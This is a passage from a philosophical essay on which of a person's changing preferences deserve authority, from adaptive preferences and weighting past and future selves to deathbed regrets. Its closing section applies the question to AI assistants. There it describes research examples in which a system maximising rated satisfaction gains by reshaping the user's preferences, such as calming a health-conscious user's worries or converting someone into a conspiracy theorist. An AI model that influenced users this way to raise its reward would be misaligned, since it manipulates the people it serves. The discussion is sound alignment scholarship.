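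The lawyer could apply Colburn's idea to herself. Suppose she says that the partnership was never worth having, and her husband suggests that she thinks so only because she is too weak to work. If she considers this honestly and her contempt for the partnership disappears, that contempt was probably sour grapes. But she might answer, "I can't work like that any more, so I'm going to put my energy into the family." This preference would be character planning, and the loss of her old options would be no reason to discount it.

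Her preference at forty deserves the same scrutiny. After missing her children's bedtimes for several years, she may have persuaded herself that they didn't mind. A heart attack can therefore end one adaptive preference as well as produce another. Critics who call ill people's preferences adaptive sometimes forget that healthy people also adjust to their jobs, marriages and commutes.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges adaptive preferences by their content. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains, she thinks it is often healthy to give up a childhood dream of becoming a great opera singer, even if the change is unconscious. She objects to adaptive preferences for things that people should not want. Her example is a set of videos that an Indian organisation made to show women more of their options. We think the videos improved women's preferences because they encouraged self-respect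 and economic independence, and we wouldn't think so if they had taught women to hide indoors. Nussbaum's approach can't settle the lawyer's choice, since work and family are both worth wanting. It might help with a patient who has depended on others for so long that she thinks her opinion no longer matters.

Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum would have to dismiss disabled people who like the lives they have. On Nussbaum's theory, their disability deprives them of a basic good, so their contentment looks like adaptation to a loss. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* answers by distinguishing whether a preference is a reliable guide to the person's own interests from whether it is a reliable guide to what society owes her. It uses figures Amartya Sen cites from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine, when only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared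 with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were more malnourished. Some of the widows may have had good reasons for feeding their children first, but they were still entitled to food and medical care. Similarly, a dying patient may sincerely say that pain hardly bothers her now, but her hospital should still offer to relieve it.

Some philosophers treat an adaptive preference as fully rational if the person approves of it on reflection. A singer who loses her voice and comes to love teaching has adapted to a loss, but it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't really want to teach. On this view, her judgement of the preference matters more than its origin.

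### Wanting to want something

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt drew attention to the preferences people have about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) used this idea to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's ordinary, first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. If he is right, the lawyer's new ranking has authority when she reflects on it and wants to be someone who puts her family first.

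The approach works well if she already disapproved of her old preference. Suppose that at forty she felt little regret about missing bedtimes but wished she felt more. The heart attack then gave her a preference that she had wanted to have and now endorses.

But she may have been proud of her ambition at forty and ashamed of it in hospital. Each self then endorses her own values and rejects the other's. Asking which endorsement she endorses doesn't help, because the two selves will probably disagree about that too.

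Higher-order preferences can also be less trustworthy than first-order ones. Marilyn Friedman imagines a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. Friedman thinks the woman may be more autonomous if she follows the first preference and tries to change the second. Likewise, the lawyer's parents may have taught her that a good mother stays at home, and in a week when she is frightened, that lesson could make her ashamed of enjoying her work. Her enjoyment might still be more her own than the shame. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak higher-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one.

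They also point to preferences about how one's preferences change. These are useful because a person's earlier and later selves might disagree about work and family but agree about which kinds of influence they accept. Before the heart attack, the lawyer might have said that she was willing to be changed by a doctor's forecast or a long talk with her husband, but not by panic or a sedative. If she still thinks so afterwards, both selves accept the same standard for judging the change.

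### When an experience changes someone's values

L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Becoming a parent is a common example, and Pettigrew (2018) notes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a terminal or chronic diagnosis can change someone's values without her choosing it. Such changes make it hard to learn from hindsight. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge people towards choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". But Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that people may approve of a transformative choice afterwards only because it changed their values. The lawyer might be delighted with her shorter hours a year later, but that wouldn't prove she had been wrong to accept the partnership.

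Regret can be just as misleading. Pettigrew describes a woman who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and regret not writing it.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* holds that only a person's feelings about a life while she is leading it affect how good it is for her. On this view, neither the lawyer's horror in hospital at the thought of returning to the firm nor her earlier belief that shorter hours would bore her would count. Only her feelings once she was back at the firm or settled in the new job would matter. This usefully excludes the opinions of selves who would never have to live with the result. But if she would adjust to either job and be equally content,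 the view gives her no way to choose.

Derek Parfit asked whether past desires still count. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, and he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision partly on what she wanted ten years ago.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

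Pettigrew disagrees with Brandt, and treats a person as something like a committee made up of her selves at different times. The present self's beliefs guide the decision, since they should already take account of what earlier selves knew. The selves' values are averaged, with a weight for each self and weights that add up to 1. For the lawyer at forty, in hospital and in later years, the value of an option is

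V = Σ p × (w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃)

where each U is how much one of these selves values the option, each w is that self's weight, and p is the probability of a particular future. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the possible futures.

Suppose that at forty the lawyer rates the partnership 8 out of 10 and the job with shorter hours 4. In hospital, she rates them 2 and 9. Assume for now that her new priorities will mostly wear off, and that she will later rate them 7 and 5.

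| Weights for her selves at forty, in hospital and later | Partnership | Shorter hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0, 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

Shorter hours come out narrowly ahead with equal weights, and well ahead if her self at forty gets no weight, as on Brandt's view. The partnership comes out ahead if most of the weight goes to the years in which she will live with the decision.

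But she doesn't know whether her priorities will wear off. If they last, her later self will also rate the partnership 2 and the shorter hours 9, and the weights in the bottom row will give totals of 3.2 and 8.0. She would lose far more by wrongly returning to the firm than by wrongly leaving it, so she should return only if she is at least 89 per cent sure that the change will wear off. Research can't yet justify anything near that level of confidence. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make resigning the greater risk.

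Pettigrew finds few strict rules for setting the weights, but suggests giving more to selves closely connected to the present self. They may share her memories, beliefs or values, or have made sacrifices that benefit her. His main argument against Brandt rests on these sacrifices. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. Most of us would think it reasonable for Roshni to take this into account. Pettigrew thinks that people can treat their own past selves in the same way, and are sometimes obliged to. If the lawyer can afford to resign only because she worked late for ten years, she owes something to her past self.

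The appeal to shared values is less helpful when illness has changed them. The lawyer in hospital and her ambitious self have little in common, so each would give the other a low weight. The choice of weights can therefore reproduce the disagreement that the average was meant to resolve.

A score of 9 out of 10 may not mean the same to a frightened patient as it did to a busy lawyer, and some philosophers deny that we can compare different selves' values at all. The result can also depend on how finely we describe the options. In Pettigrew's example, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he splits adoption into two possibilities, that the child turns out introverted or extroverted, its score falls to 0, because the parent's feelings about each possibility will change as the child grows up. Pettigrew thinks he can deal with this problem, but a patient who tries the calculation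 might not notice it.

### The atheist who asks for a priest

Pettigrew also discusses a deathbed case that Brandt attributes to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has taken pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed, he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should call one. Brandt tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and that we can ignore it. But as Pettigrew points out, Brandt had already dismissed Bill's past values, so Bill would have nothing left to guide him.

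Pettigrew himself thinks Bill's values haven't changed. Bill is like someone who values his health but takes another chocolate anyway. Terror has interfered with the usual link between his values and his actions, and he shouldn't call the priest because he is still an atheist at heart. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who is moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to Rome and converts while she believes she has many years to live. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest. Her conversion seems a real change of values, and few people would want to refuse her request.

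The comparison suggests that we should look at how a preference arose, not at how close to death the person was when she expressed it. This test is harder to apply to Bill than Pettigrew implies, because fear may have tempted him away from his values or led him to values he now sincerely holds, and someone at his bedside might not be able to tell which. We should also ask whether we would judge the reverse case the same way. If a lifelong Catholic lost her faith in her last week and sent the priest away, some people who call Bill's request a temptation might call her refusal honest.

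### Tests a person could use

None of these theories gives a complete method for choosing between the preferences of a person's different selves, but together they suggest some practical checks.

Full-information theories give a reason to check the beliefs behind a preference. The lawyer could ask her cardiologist to repeat the forecast once she is less frightened, and ask colleagues who have moved to shorter hours what an ordinary week is like. If her preference depended on a mistake, she should reconsider it. But accurate beliefs may still leave her with two reasonable rankings, just as Parfit might have known everything about poetry and still stopped wanting to write it.

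Brandt's idea of repeated exposure suggests checking whether the preference survives after the strongest emotion has passed. None of the theories specifies how long to wait, and a dying patient may have no later time at which to check. If a person's preference fades, the reason may be that she has returned to her old routine, not that the preference was mistaken. Some emotions are also part of the values themselves, so a parent shouldn't wait until she feels less love for her children before deciding how much time to spend with them.

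A preference should also not depend on arbitrary cues. Her husband could test this by raising the subject on different days, sometimes starting with the job and sometimes with the family, much as Sobel's ice-cream tasters vary the order of the flavours. He could also ask a friend to raise it when he and the children aren't there. But it can be hard to tell which cues are arbitrary. A word puzzle that happens to mention pacifism clearly is one, but a daily visit from her children may sway her answer while also reminding her of what she would miss while at the office. Colburn's account suggests asking whether she would keep the preference if she knew what had prompted it.

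Finally, she can look for a preference she endorses from several standpoints, such as ill and well, or at the office and at home. Perhaps at forty, in hospital and a year later, she would have agreed that she should be home for dinner on most weekdays. Such a preference has a strong claim to authority, and she can act on it without deciding which self was right about everything else. But all her selves had the same parents and may have absorbed the same prejudices, so their agreement isn't proof. If they still disagree about the partnership, she has to decide how much weight to give each one.

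## Arguments for and against trusting the view from the deathbed

If the lawyer's selves can't agree, she could give the most weight to the one closest to death. This is popular advice. Graduation speakers quote the dying, and people unsure about a job offer try to imagine what they will think of it at the end of their lives. Philosophers and novelists have given better arguments than the speakers, though some of them were defending a slightly different idea.

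### What facing death might correct

In the first century, Seneca addressed *On the Shortness of Life* to Paulinus, who managed Rome's grain supply. He argues that life is long enough, but that most people waste most of it because they live as if it will never end. They guard their money but give their time to anyone who asks. They plan to retire at fifty or sixty, though they may not live that long. Seneca describes men who fall ill, cry out that they have been fools and never really lived, and promise to live at leisure if they recover. The lawyer said much the same to her husband in hospital.

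Seneca's argument supports the evidential reading, because her hospital answer no longer assumes that evenings with her children can wait.

Tolstoy's novella *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* (1886) adds an argument about other people's approval. Ivan Ilyich is a judge who has arranged his career, his marriage and his drawing room to suit the opinion of respectable people. As he is dying, he remembers a textbook syllogism: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. He had always accepted it but never applied it to himself. Later he wonders whether his whole life has been wrong. He remembers suppressing faint impulses to resist what his superiors thought good, and suspects that those impulses were real and the rest of his life was false.

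This is a persuasive version of the evidential reading because Ivan Ilyich appeals to impulses he felt years before he fell ill. A man who can't be promoted again also has less reason to hide such impulses from himself. But Tolstoy was writing fiction and could decide what they were worth. A real judge might pick a few moments of rebellion out of thirty contented years because they suit his present mood. Dying people also depend on others for food, washing and company, which could make them care more about approval, at least from their families.

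Someone near the end of life can also see nearly all of it, whereas the lawyer at forty had to guess how the partnership would turn out. But knowing the whole story doesn't settle how to judge it. In *Coping*, Bovens (2021) describes a friend, a retired doctor, who was proud only of having traced his family tree. When Bovens asked about his patients, the doctor answered that most were dead and the rest would die someday. Bovens replied that the healing had done good at the time. They agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether an achievement has to last. Being close to death may even favour the doctor's view, since a person who will soon be gone has reason to care about what remains.

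### What Heidegger meant by being-towards-death

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger uses "being-towards-death" to mean how a person relates to her own death throughout her life, which she can do well or badly at any age. He distinguishes this from the event of dying and from brooding about when it will come. People sometimes cite the book in support of deathbed wisdom, but the relation to death it describes is not specific to the end of life.

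Heidegger thinks people usually hide from death by saying "one dies", as if it happened to nobody in particular. He cites Tolstoy's novella in a footnote for showing how this evasion breaks down. The alternative, which he calls anticipation, is to live with death as a possibility that is certain, could be realised at any moment, and nobody else can take over. Someone who does this stops living by conventional opinion and takes responsibility for choosing her own life.

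Heidegger doesn't say what the lawyer will choose. She could accept the partnership in full awareness of her death or because ambitious people generally do, and he would object only to the second. He also doesn't rank the opinions of dying people above anyone else's. He contrasts anticipation with waiting for an event, so a patient counting the weeks in her prognosis might be further from anticipation than a healthy woman of thirty.

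Seneca's argument has a similar limit. He wanted Paulinus to change his life while still healthy, and he mocked people who waited for an illness to teach them. If the benefit comes from taking mortality seriously, people can get it decades before they die, without the pain and the drugs. These writers give us a reason to think about death, but much less reason to defer to people who are dying.

### What dying people say they regret

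The best-known list of deathbed regrets comes from Bronnie Ware, an Australian writer and songwriter who spent several years caring for dying people in their homes, usually for their last three to twelve weeks. Her essay, reprinted in DailyGood's *Top Five Regrets of the Dying*, lists these:

- not having had the courage to live a life true to oneself
- having worked so hard
- not having had the courage to express one's feelings
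- having lost touch with friends
- not having let oneself be happier

According to Ware, not living a life true to oneself was the most common regret, and every man she nursed regretted having worked so hard. She doesn't report how many patients there were, how she recorded their words, or how often anyone mentioned anything not on her list of regrets. Her account is one carer's recollections, and she says the themes came up when patients were "questioned about any regrets they had".

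In *Deathbed Regret Is Far*, the economist Robin Hanson reports a contrary recollection from his wife, who had supported ten dying patients a week for ten years as a hospice social worker. She asked open questions such as "tell us about your life", and couldn't remember any of about 5,000 patients spontaneously expressing a general regret about their life. Some apologised to particular people, or were sorry that they would never see Europe.

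The figure of 5,000 seems to come from multiplying ten patients a week by fifty weeks a year by ten years, which counts some people more than once unless she had ten new patients every week. But even several hundred patients would be a lot to hear no general regrets from. Her account is also a second-hand memory. Ware has since said that she was often alone with a patient for twelve hours a day and that people raised their regrets as they came to trust her, which a visiting social worker might not see. Both accounts can be true if dying people rarely volunteer such regrets but can come up with them when a companion asks.

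What patients talk about depends heavily on what they are asked. In Dignity Therapy, a conversation that helps patients leave a record for their families, the therapist asks when they felt most alive, what they accomplished and what they are proudest of. *The Value of Dignity in Prison* prints all 11 questions, and none is about regret. In *Meaning of Life Therapy*, researchers analysed letters that palliative patients had written about their lives. The eight themes included family, but also achievements and recognition in work and society. Someone who read only these letters might advise students to find a job they will be proud of.

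Systematic evidence about regret itself is thin. When the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012), in *On the Epistemic Status of Deathbed Regrets*, searched a database of psychology research, the closest thing he found was an article about elderly East Germans, whose greatest regret was having been victims of war. Later researchers have come nearer to the subject:

- *What are the personal last wishes of people with a life-limiting illness?* covers 361 palliative care patients, but asks about wishes. A wish to see the sea again needn't imply any regret about the past.
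- *Psychosocial Issues and Experiences of Advanced Stage Lung Cancer Patients* reports that regret and questioning of past lifestyles were important to patients coming to terms with themselves. With lung cancer, some of this may be about smoking.
- *Perspectives on existential loneliness* reports interviews with older people, some of them in palliative care, who expressed remorse about things they had or hadn't done.

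These studies confirm that some dying people have regrets, but they don't show how common each regret is, so they can't support a top five. *Existential Suffering in Palliative Care*, a scholarly article, still repeats Ware's list in its discussion of regret at the end of life.

*An Unscathed Past in the Face of Death* (Rudert, Reutner and colleagues, 2015) tested whether thoughts of death bring out regrets at all. In the standard writing task, 83 Americans wrote about either death or dental pain, then selected regrets from a list of 16. Those who wrote about death selected 6.39 on average, compared with 8.07 for those who wrote about dental pain. In two further experiments, people wrote down their own regrets and again reported fewer after the death task. Rudert and colleagues think that people reminded of death play down their mistakes to protect their self-esteem.

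These volunteers weren't on their deathbeds. Many results from the same writing task have also failed to replicate, so this finding needs replicating. If it did apply to dying patients, it would affect both sides of the argument. The social worker might have heard so little regret because her patients were defending themselves against it.

### Advice without consequences

Schwitzgebel's main worry is that the dying don't have to live by their own advice. If a man of 45 says "Pursue your dreams! Don't worry about money!", his friends can ask why he hasn't quit his job. The prospect of following his own advice may also help him imagine the stress of giving up a salary. A dying grandfather can forget that stress and compare his actual life with a fantasy. Schwitzgebel prefers the wisdom of 45-year-olds, who can look equally far back and ahead, and he notes that some of them also think we should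 pursue our dreams within reason.

A defender of deathbed advice could reply that a person with nothing at stake has less reason to mislead us. A 45-year-old partner who praises the firm may be trying to recruit the lawyer, or to convince himself that he chose well. This is a good answer to doubts about the dying man's honesty, but it doesn't show that he has worked out what his family would have lived on if he had worked less. He can speak with some authority about what long hours did to his marriage because he lived through it, but he has never experienced the drawbacks of the life he recommends.

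Judging a life at 45 has drawbacks too. The partner doesn't yet know whether his children will speak to him when they grow up. Ivan Ilyich died at 45, and for most of his last year he would have been a poor source of advice on how to live.

### A short horizon

Advice that suits someone with six weeks to live may be bad for someone with sixty years left. OnlySky's *The deathbed perspective* points out that if people knew they were dying, they would make very different choices, such as quitting their jobs. Their shorter time horizon could explain these choices, even if they had gained no new insight into what matters.

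The essay also suggests a way round the problem, which is for readers to imagine that they are on their deathbed, then that they get a last-minute reprieve with many healthy years ahead, and to ask how they would live. This reminds them that time is limited without having them assume that it has almost run out. Seneca's sick men also made their promises on the condition that they would recover, although he didn't seem to expect much of them.

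The objection is also weaker against regrets than against advice. A dying man who wishes he had seen more of his children when they were small is judging years when he had most of his life ahead of him, not deciding how to spend his last six weeks. His short horizon could still mislead him if he can no longer remember how much he felt he had to prepare for the future back then.

### Risks that look safe afterwards

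Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Schwitzgebel argues that it makes it easy for people to regret the sacrifices they made out of caution. A man who saved for forty years and never came close to losing his house may decide he would have been fine without the money. Someone who worked hard to prove she could succeed may feel she should have known it all along.

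Suppose that one family in ten will at some point suffer a disaster that only large savings can get them through, and nobody can tell in advance which family. If ten men work overtime to build up those savings, nine will die without having needed them. All nine might say on their deathbeds that they worked too hard, although saving may have been the right decision for all of them. The tenth is more likely to be grateful for the overtime.

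One reply is that people can regret how something turned out without thinking that they chose badly. In *Unfinished Business and Experiences of Bereaved Families of Patients with Cancer*, a survey of 319 bereaved relatives, 87.8 per cent agreed that they had some regrets but had probably done their best at the time. The respondents were not dying themselves, and the survey combined regret and having done their best in a single statement, so nobody could agree with only one, but the combination is familiar. A listener should ask a dying man whether he regrets his decision or only how it turned out, because only a bad decision is a reason for her to decide differently.

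Some of what looks like hindsight was knowable at the time. A partner in a firm who still worked sixty hours a week at sixty-two, with his mortgage paid off and a full pension, can't justify those hours by pointing to an uncertain future. If he says he should have stopped earlier, he is probably right.

### Ideals seen from a distance

Hanson explains deathbed regrets by drawing on the idea that people think about distant things in a more idealistic and sociable way than things close at hand. People looking back over a whole life see it from a distance, so they think of friendship and happiness and overlook tiredness and tax bills. Hanson also mentions studies in which people became more likely to regret passing up a pleasure as time went by. Schwitzgebel similarly notices that when he looks back on his own life, he can always imagine having seized each day with more energy, and he forgets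 that nobody could keep this up.

But distance can also correct the tendency to overrate what is urgent. At six o'clock on a Tuesday, a client's email seems more important than dinner. Graham (2012), in *The Top of My Todo List*, observes that all five of Ware's regrets are errors of omission, which people make by default. Someone can lose touch with a friend without ever deciding to, because each week something else is more pressing, and only a longer view shows what the weeks add up to. The lawyer's ideals are also part of what she wants, so it would be odd to ignore them just because she notices them best from a distance. They are less helpful for deciding how many evenings a week to keep free, which depends on details that a distant view leaves out.

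Hanson also suggests that many of these regrets are disguised boasts. "I worked too hard" can mean "I sacrificed so much for you." This is plausible for some general regrets, but particular ones are often unflattering. A man in palliative care told the researchers studying existential loneliness that he used to pay for his mother to travel whenever he felt guilty about her. She had wanted him to sit at her kitchen table for half an hour, which he had considered a waste of time. This is hard to hear as a boast. He also knew what he could have done instead, and it would have required very little of him. Regrets like his deserve more trust than a wish to have been happier.

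Hanson also argues that dying people are often in great pain and muddled, so we shouldn't expect them to be at their most perceptive. As with the will to live, a companion can check for this by asking again when the person is more lucid.

### The sayings that listeners choose

In 2018 the blogger Rikard Hjort coined the term "deathbed fallacy", which Boing Boing's *Why deathbed regrets don't make good life guidance* summarises as the tendency to treat end-of-life regrets as guidance for everyone. Hjort argued that dying is an unrepresentative state, and that someone in the middle of a meaningful career may reasonably go to work most days and let a few friendships lapse.

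Even if every dying person spoke wisely, we would hear only what others chose to repeat. Economists joke about a dying colleague whose one regret is a family holiday at a lake, because a rival published his idea while he was away. A graduation speaker would not repeat that regret. Ware's list has lasted because readers like it, and LADbible's *Woman who spent 8 years working in palliative care* (2026) still presented it as news in October 2026. Patients' own writing may also be selective. Quartz's *the things dying people care about reveal a lot*, an article on research into people who wrote publicly about their deaths, warns that those with unspeakable regrets may be less inclined to write.

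The best reply is that popular advice can still be correct. Graham found the list plausible because he could see himself making at least four of the five mistakes. That is a reasonable way to use it, but his evidence then comes from his own life, and the list would have been just as useful to him if Ware had collected it from people who weren't dying.

### "I wish I hadn't worked so hard"

Suppose a retired partner at the lawyer's firm says this to her a month before he dies. It may be true of his past and still be wrong as advice about her future.

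As a statement about his past, it is fairly good evidence that he missed things he now thinks were worth more than some of his work. It is weaker evidence that he thought so then. What he said at the time would be a better guide, as with the lawyer. If he complained every Sunday night for thirty years, Seneca's explanation fits him well. But he may have loved the work until he retired, and come to value his family more once he had grandchildren and no longer had clients. He may also be apologising to his children, in which case it doesn't matter whether he would have worked less.

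Ware reports that every male patient regretted working too hard, but these men presumably didn't all work equally hard. If those who worked moderate hours regretted it as much as those who worked long hours, we can't use the regret to tell who worked too much. To find out, researchers would have to compare dying people's regrets with records of their hours, and include people who had worked little. Some of those people might wish they had done more. The poet John Keats, ill with tuberculosis in his mid-twenties, wrote in a letter that Bovens quotes, "I have left no immortal work behind me."

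As advice, the sentence leaves out almost everything the lawyer needs to know, including how much less the dying man would have worked, in which years, and what he would have given up. Suppose he worked sixty hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for forty years, and had one child, a daughter who lived at home for eighteen of those years. Working ten hours less each week would have freed 19,200 hours, but only 8,640 of them while she lived at home. If he regrets missing her childhood, that is a reason for a parent to cut back during those years, but it gives little reason to a 24-year-old with no children and large debts.

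What work is like for the listener also matters. In *contemplating my deathbed*, the former *BMJ* editor Richard Smith, then 58, considered Ware's list and decided that the regret about working too hard didn't worry him. His wife would say that he worked all the time, but he found it hard to tell his work from play. He admitted that he might feel differently on his deathbed. Ware adds that many of her female patients hadn't been breadwinners, so the men may often have been supporting a family alone. A lawyer whose husband also earns a salary could give up some income more safely than those men could.

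The retired partner's regret is more useful to the lawyer as the result of an experiment than as an instruction. In *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, White quotes Nietzsche's description of a thinker who treats his own actions as experiments, and success and failure as "answers above all". The partner has tried one way of living for forty years and can report how it went. He needs nobody's approval to spend his last month seeing his daughter instead of finishing his memoirs, but he has no such authority over the lawyer's next thirty years. She can still ask him which years he would want back and how much income he would have given up for them. If he says that he missed the years when his daughter was small, and would have taken a third less money to have them, she can compare that with her own children's ages and mortgage.

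## Which moment's preferences an AI system should serve

Suppose an AI assistant has handled the lawyer's email and calendar for years, and from her hospital bed she tells it to send the firm her resignation. It could send the letter at once, suggest that she wait, or show her what she wrote when she accepted the partnership. What it does depends on how its developers built it, and they may never have thought about a case like hers.

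### How AI systems learn what people want

Developers can't write down everything users want, so they mostly infer it from ratings and choices. The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Recommender systems, which choose videos or songs to show, learn mainly from behaviour such as clicks.

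Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that these methods usually assume people choose what they value more, with some random error. For a choice between A and B, a common formula is

P(A) = exp(βU(A)) / (exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B)))

where P(A) is the probability that the person picks A, U is how much she values each option, and β is how reliably she picks the one she values more. If β is zero, she picks at random.

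Suppose the assistant has recorded 20 choices the lawyer made between work and family, ten before her heart attack and ten soon after. She chose work nine times before and once after. If developers fit the formula to all 20 choices, it gives work and family equal value, because she chose each half the time. The assistant would treat her as indifferent, although she had a clear preference in both periods. A single fixed reward function can't represent this change because it doesn't take the date as an input.

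Developers could describe her preferences better by letting the scores depend on her circumstances, with one set for the office and another for the hospital. But a resignation sent from the hospital affects her for years after she leaves it, and developers would still have to decide which set should guide that decision.

Her choices also can't show how clearly she was thinking. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour alone, without assumptions about what counts as rational. If she resigns in tears, she may be thinking rationally and prefer her family, or she may be panicking and prefer her work. Asking her would help, but they report that recommender systems have largely dropped users' stated ratings because these predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. An assistant built the same way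 would give little weight to what she said in hospital, when she could make few choices.

The ratings used in RLHF usually come from people other than the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and don't say what they would want for their own lives. RLHF can therefore teach an assistant how to treat people in the lawyer's position, but the assistant has to learn her priorities from her.

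### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI system could try to serve people's idealised preferences instead of what they ask for. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

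Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to apply this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The proposal resembles the full-information theories that philosophers apply to a single life, but adds the difficulty of combining everyone's wishes.

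In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred's hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. We could treat fear the same way. If the lawyer thinks people shouldn't make decisions in a panic, and would take back her resignation once she was calm, then resigning isn't part of her volition.

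But this reasoning depends on Fred's opinion of hatred. Another patient might believe that fear shows her what she loves, and she wouldn't want anyone to remove its influence. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that people's wishes should also determine how the AI extrapolates those wishes. But if the lawyer's selves disagree about whether to trust fear, their idealised preferences will differ too.

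Yudkowsky recognized that extrapolation can fail. In his terms, a person's volition has "spread" when it is unpredictable, "muddle" when it contradicts itself, and "distance" when it would be hard to explain to her present self. The lawyer's volition has spread, because nobody can predict how long her new priorities will last, and muddle if she would miss whichever job she gave up. When there is too much spread or muddle, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. He also wanted it to be quicker to prevent something people would regret than to push them towards a particular good. An assistant following this advice might help the lawyer ask for leave and keep the resignation letter as a draft.

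Yudkowsky gave a stricter rule for dealings between people. A friend should extrapolate Fred's wishes only as far as Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thought a machine able to grant any wish needed different precautions. An assistant that sends emails seems closer to the friend than to that machine.

### When the system can change the person

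An assistant that talks to someone every day may change what they want while trying to serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up content with a situation that would horrify her earlier self.

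Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step to collect reward. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, which can affect the next s and θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can earn a high reward under one and a low reward under another.

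In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. After three steps the total is 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps.

These numbers don't show that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure could make it look desirable. For example, a busy man might hate his first frank conversation about dying but later be glad of every one he has had. The mathematics would be the same whether we thought he had been enlightened or manipulated.

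Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment, added up | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, looking back | Her earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It can lock in old preferences or make her later self miserable |
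| Natural shifts reward | Hers as she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | It may permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers at the present step only | The system is less capable and can still gain from quick influence |
| Privileged reward | That of one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
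| ParetoUD | Hers in every state she could reach, none worse off than without the system | It often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward judges each period of the lawyer's life by the preferences she has during it. If she lives another thirty years, her week in hospital is one week in about 1,560, so it would count for very little. Initial reward depends on when the assistant started learning. An assistant she had set up at forty would defend the partnership, while one her husband had set up beside her hospital bed would defend the resignation. Final reward would judge everything by the preferences of a future self, possibly one on her deathbed.

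Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. They do not object to this approach if the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour, but choosing those preferences is difficult.

Under ParetoUD, their own proposal, a system may act only if every possible version of the person would rate the action at least as highly as the system doing nothing. An assistant could probably keep the lawyer's weekday evenings free of unimportant meetings, but it couldn't help her resign, because her ambitious self would object. The rule also gives a veto to every version of her that the system could produce, including ones she would hate to become. This protects her from harm by any self's standards, but people would soon stop using an assistant that couldn't help with any hard case.

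Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right for all cases, even when they assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change. Real developers would also have to learn how those preferences change. Still, Carroll and colleagues note that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

### Learning and real changes of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the problem more manageable by asking why a preference changed. If the lawyer has learned something, the assistant can try to serve her informed preferences. For example, it could find out that she misheard her prognosis, help her get the correct one, and act on what she then says she wants. It might also try to predict what she would conclude after thinking for longer.

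If a person's values have changed through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming experience, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so an AI system can't choose between them on that basis. An assistant that serves only her current preferences could gain by changing them. One that averages her preferences across different times must decide how much weight to give each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averaging treats her as a series of separate people and overlooks the unity of a single life. For example, she makes plans at forty that she expects to carry out at fifty.

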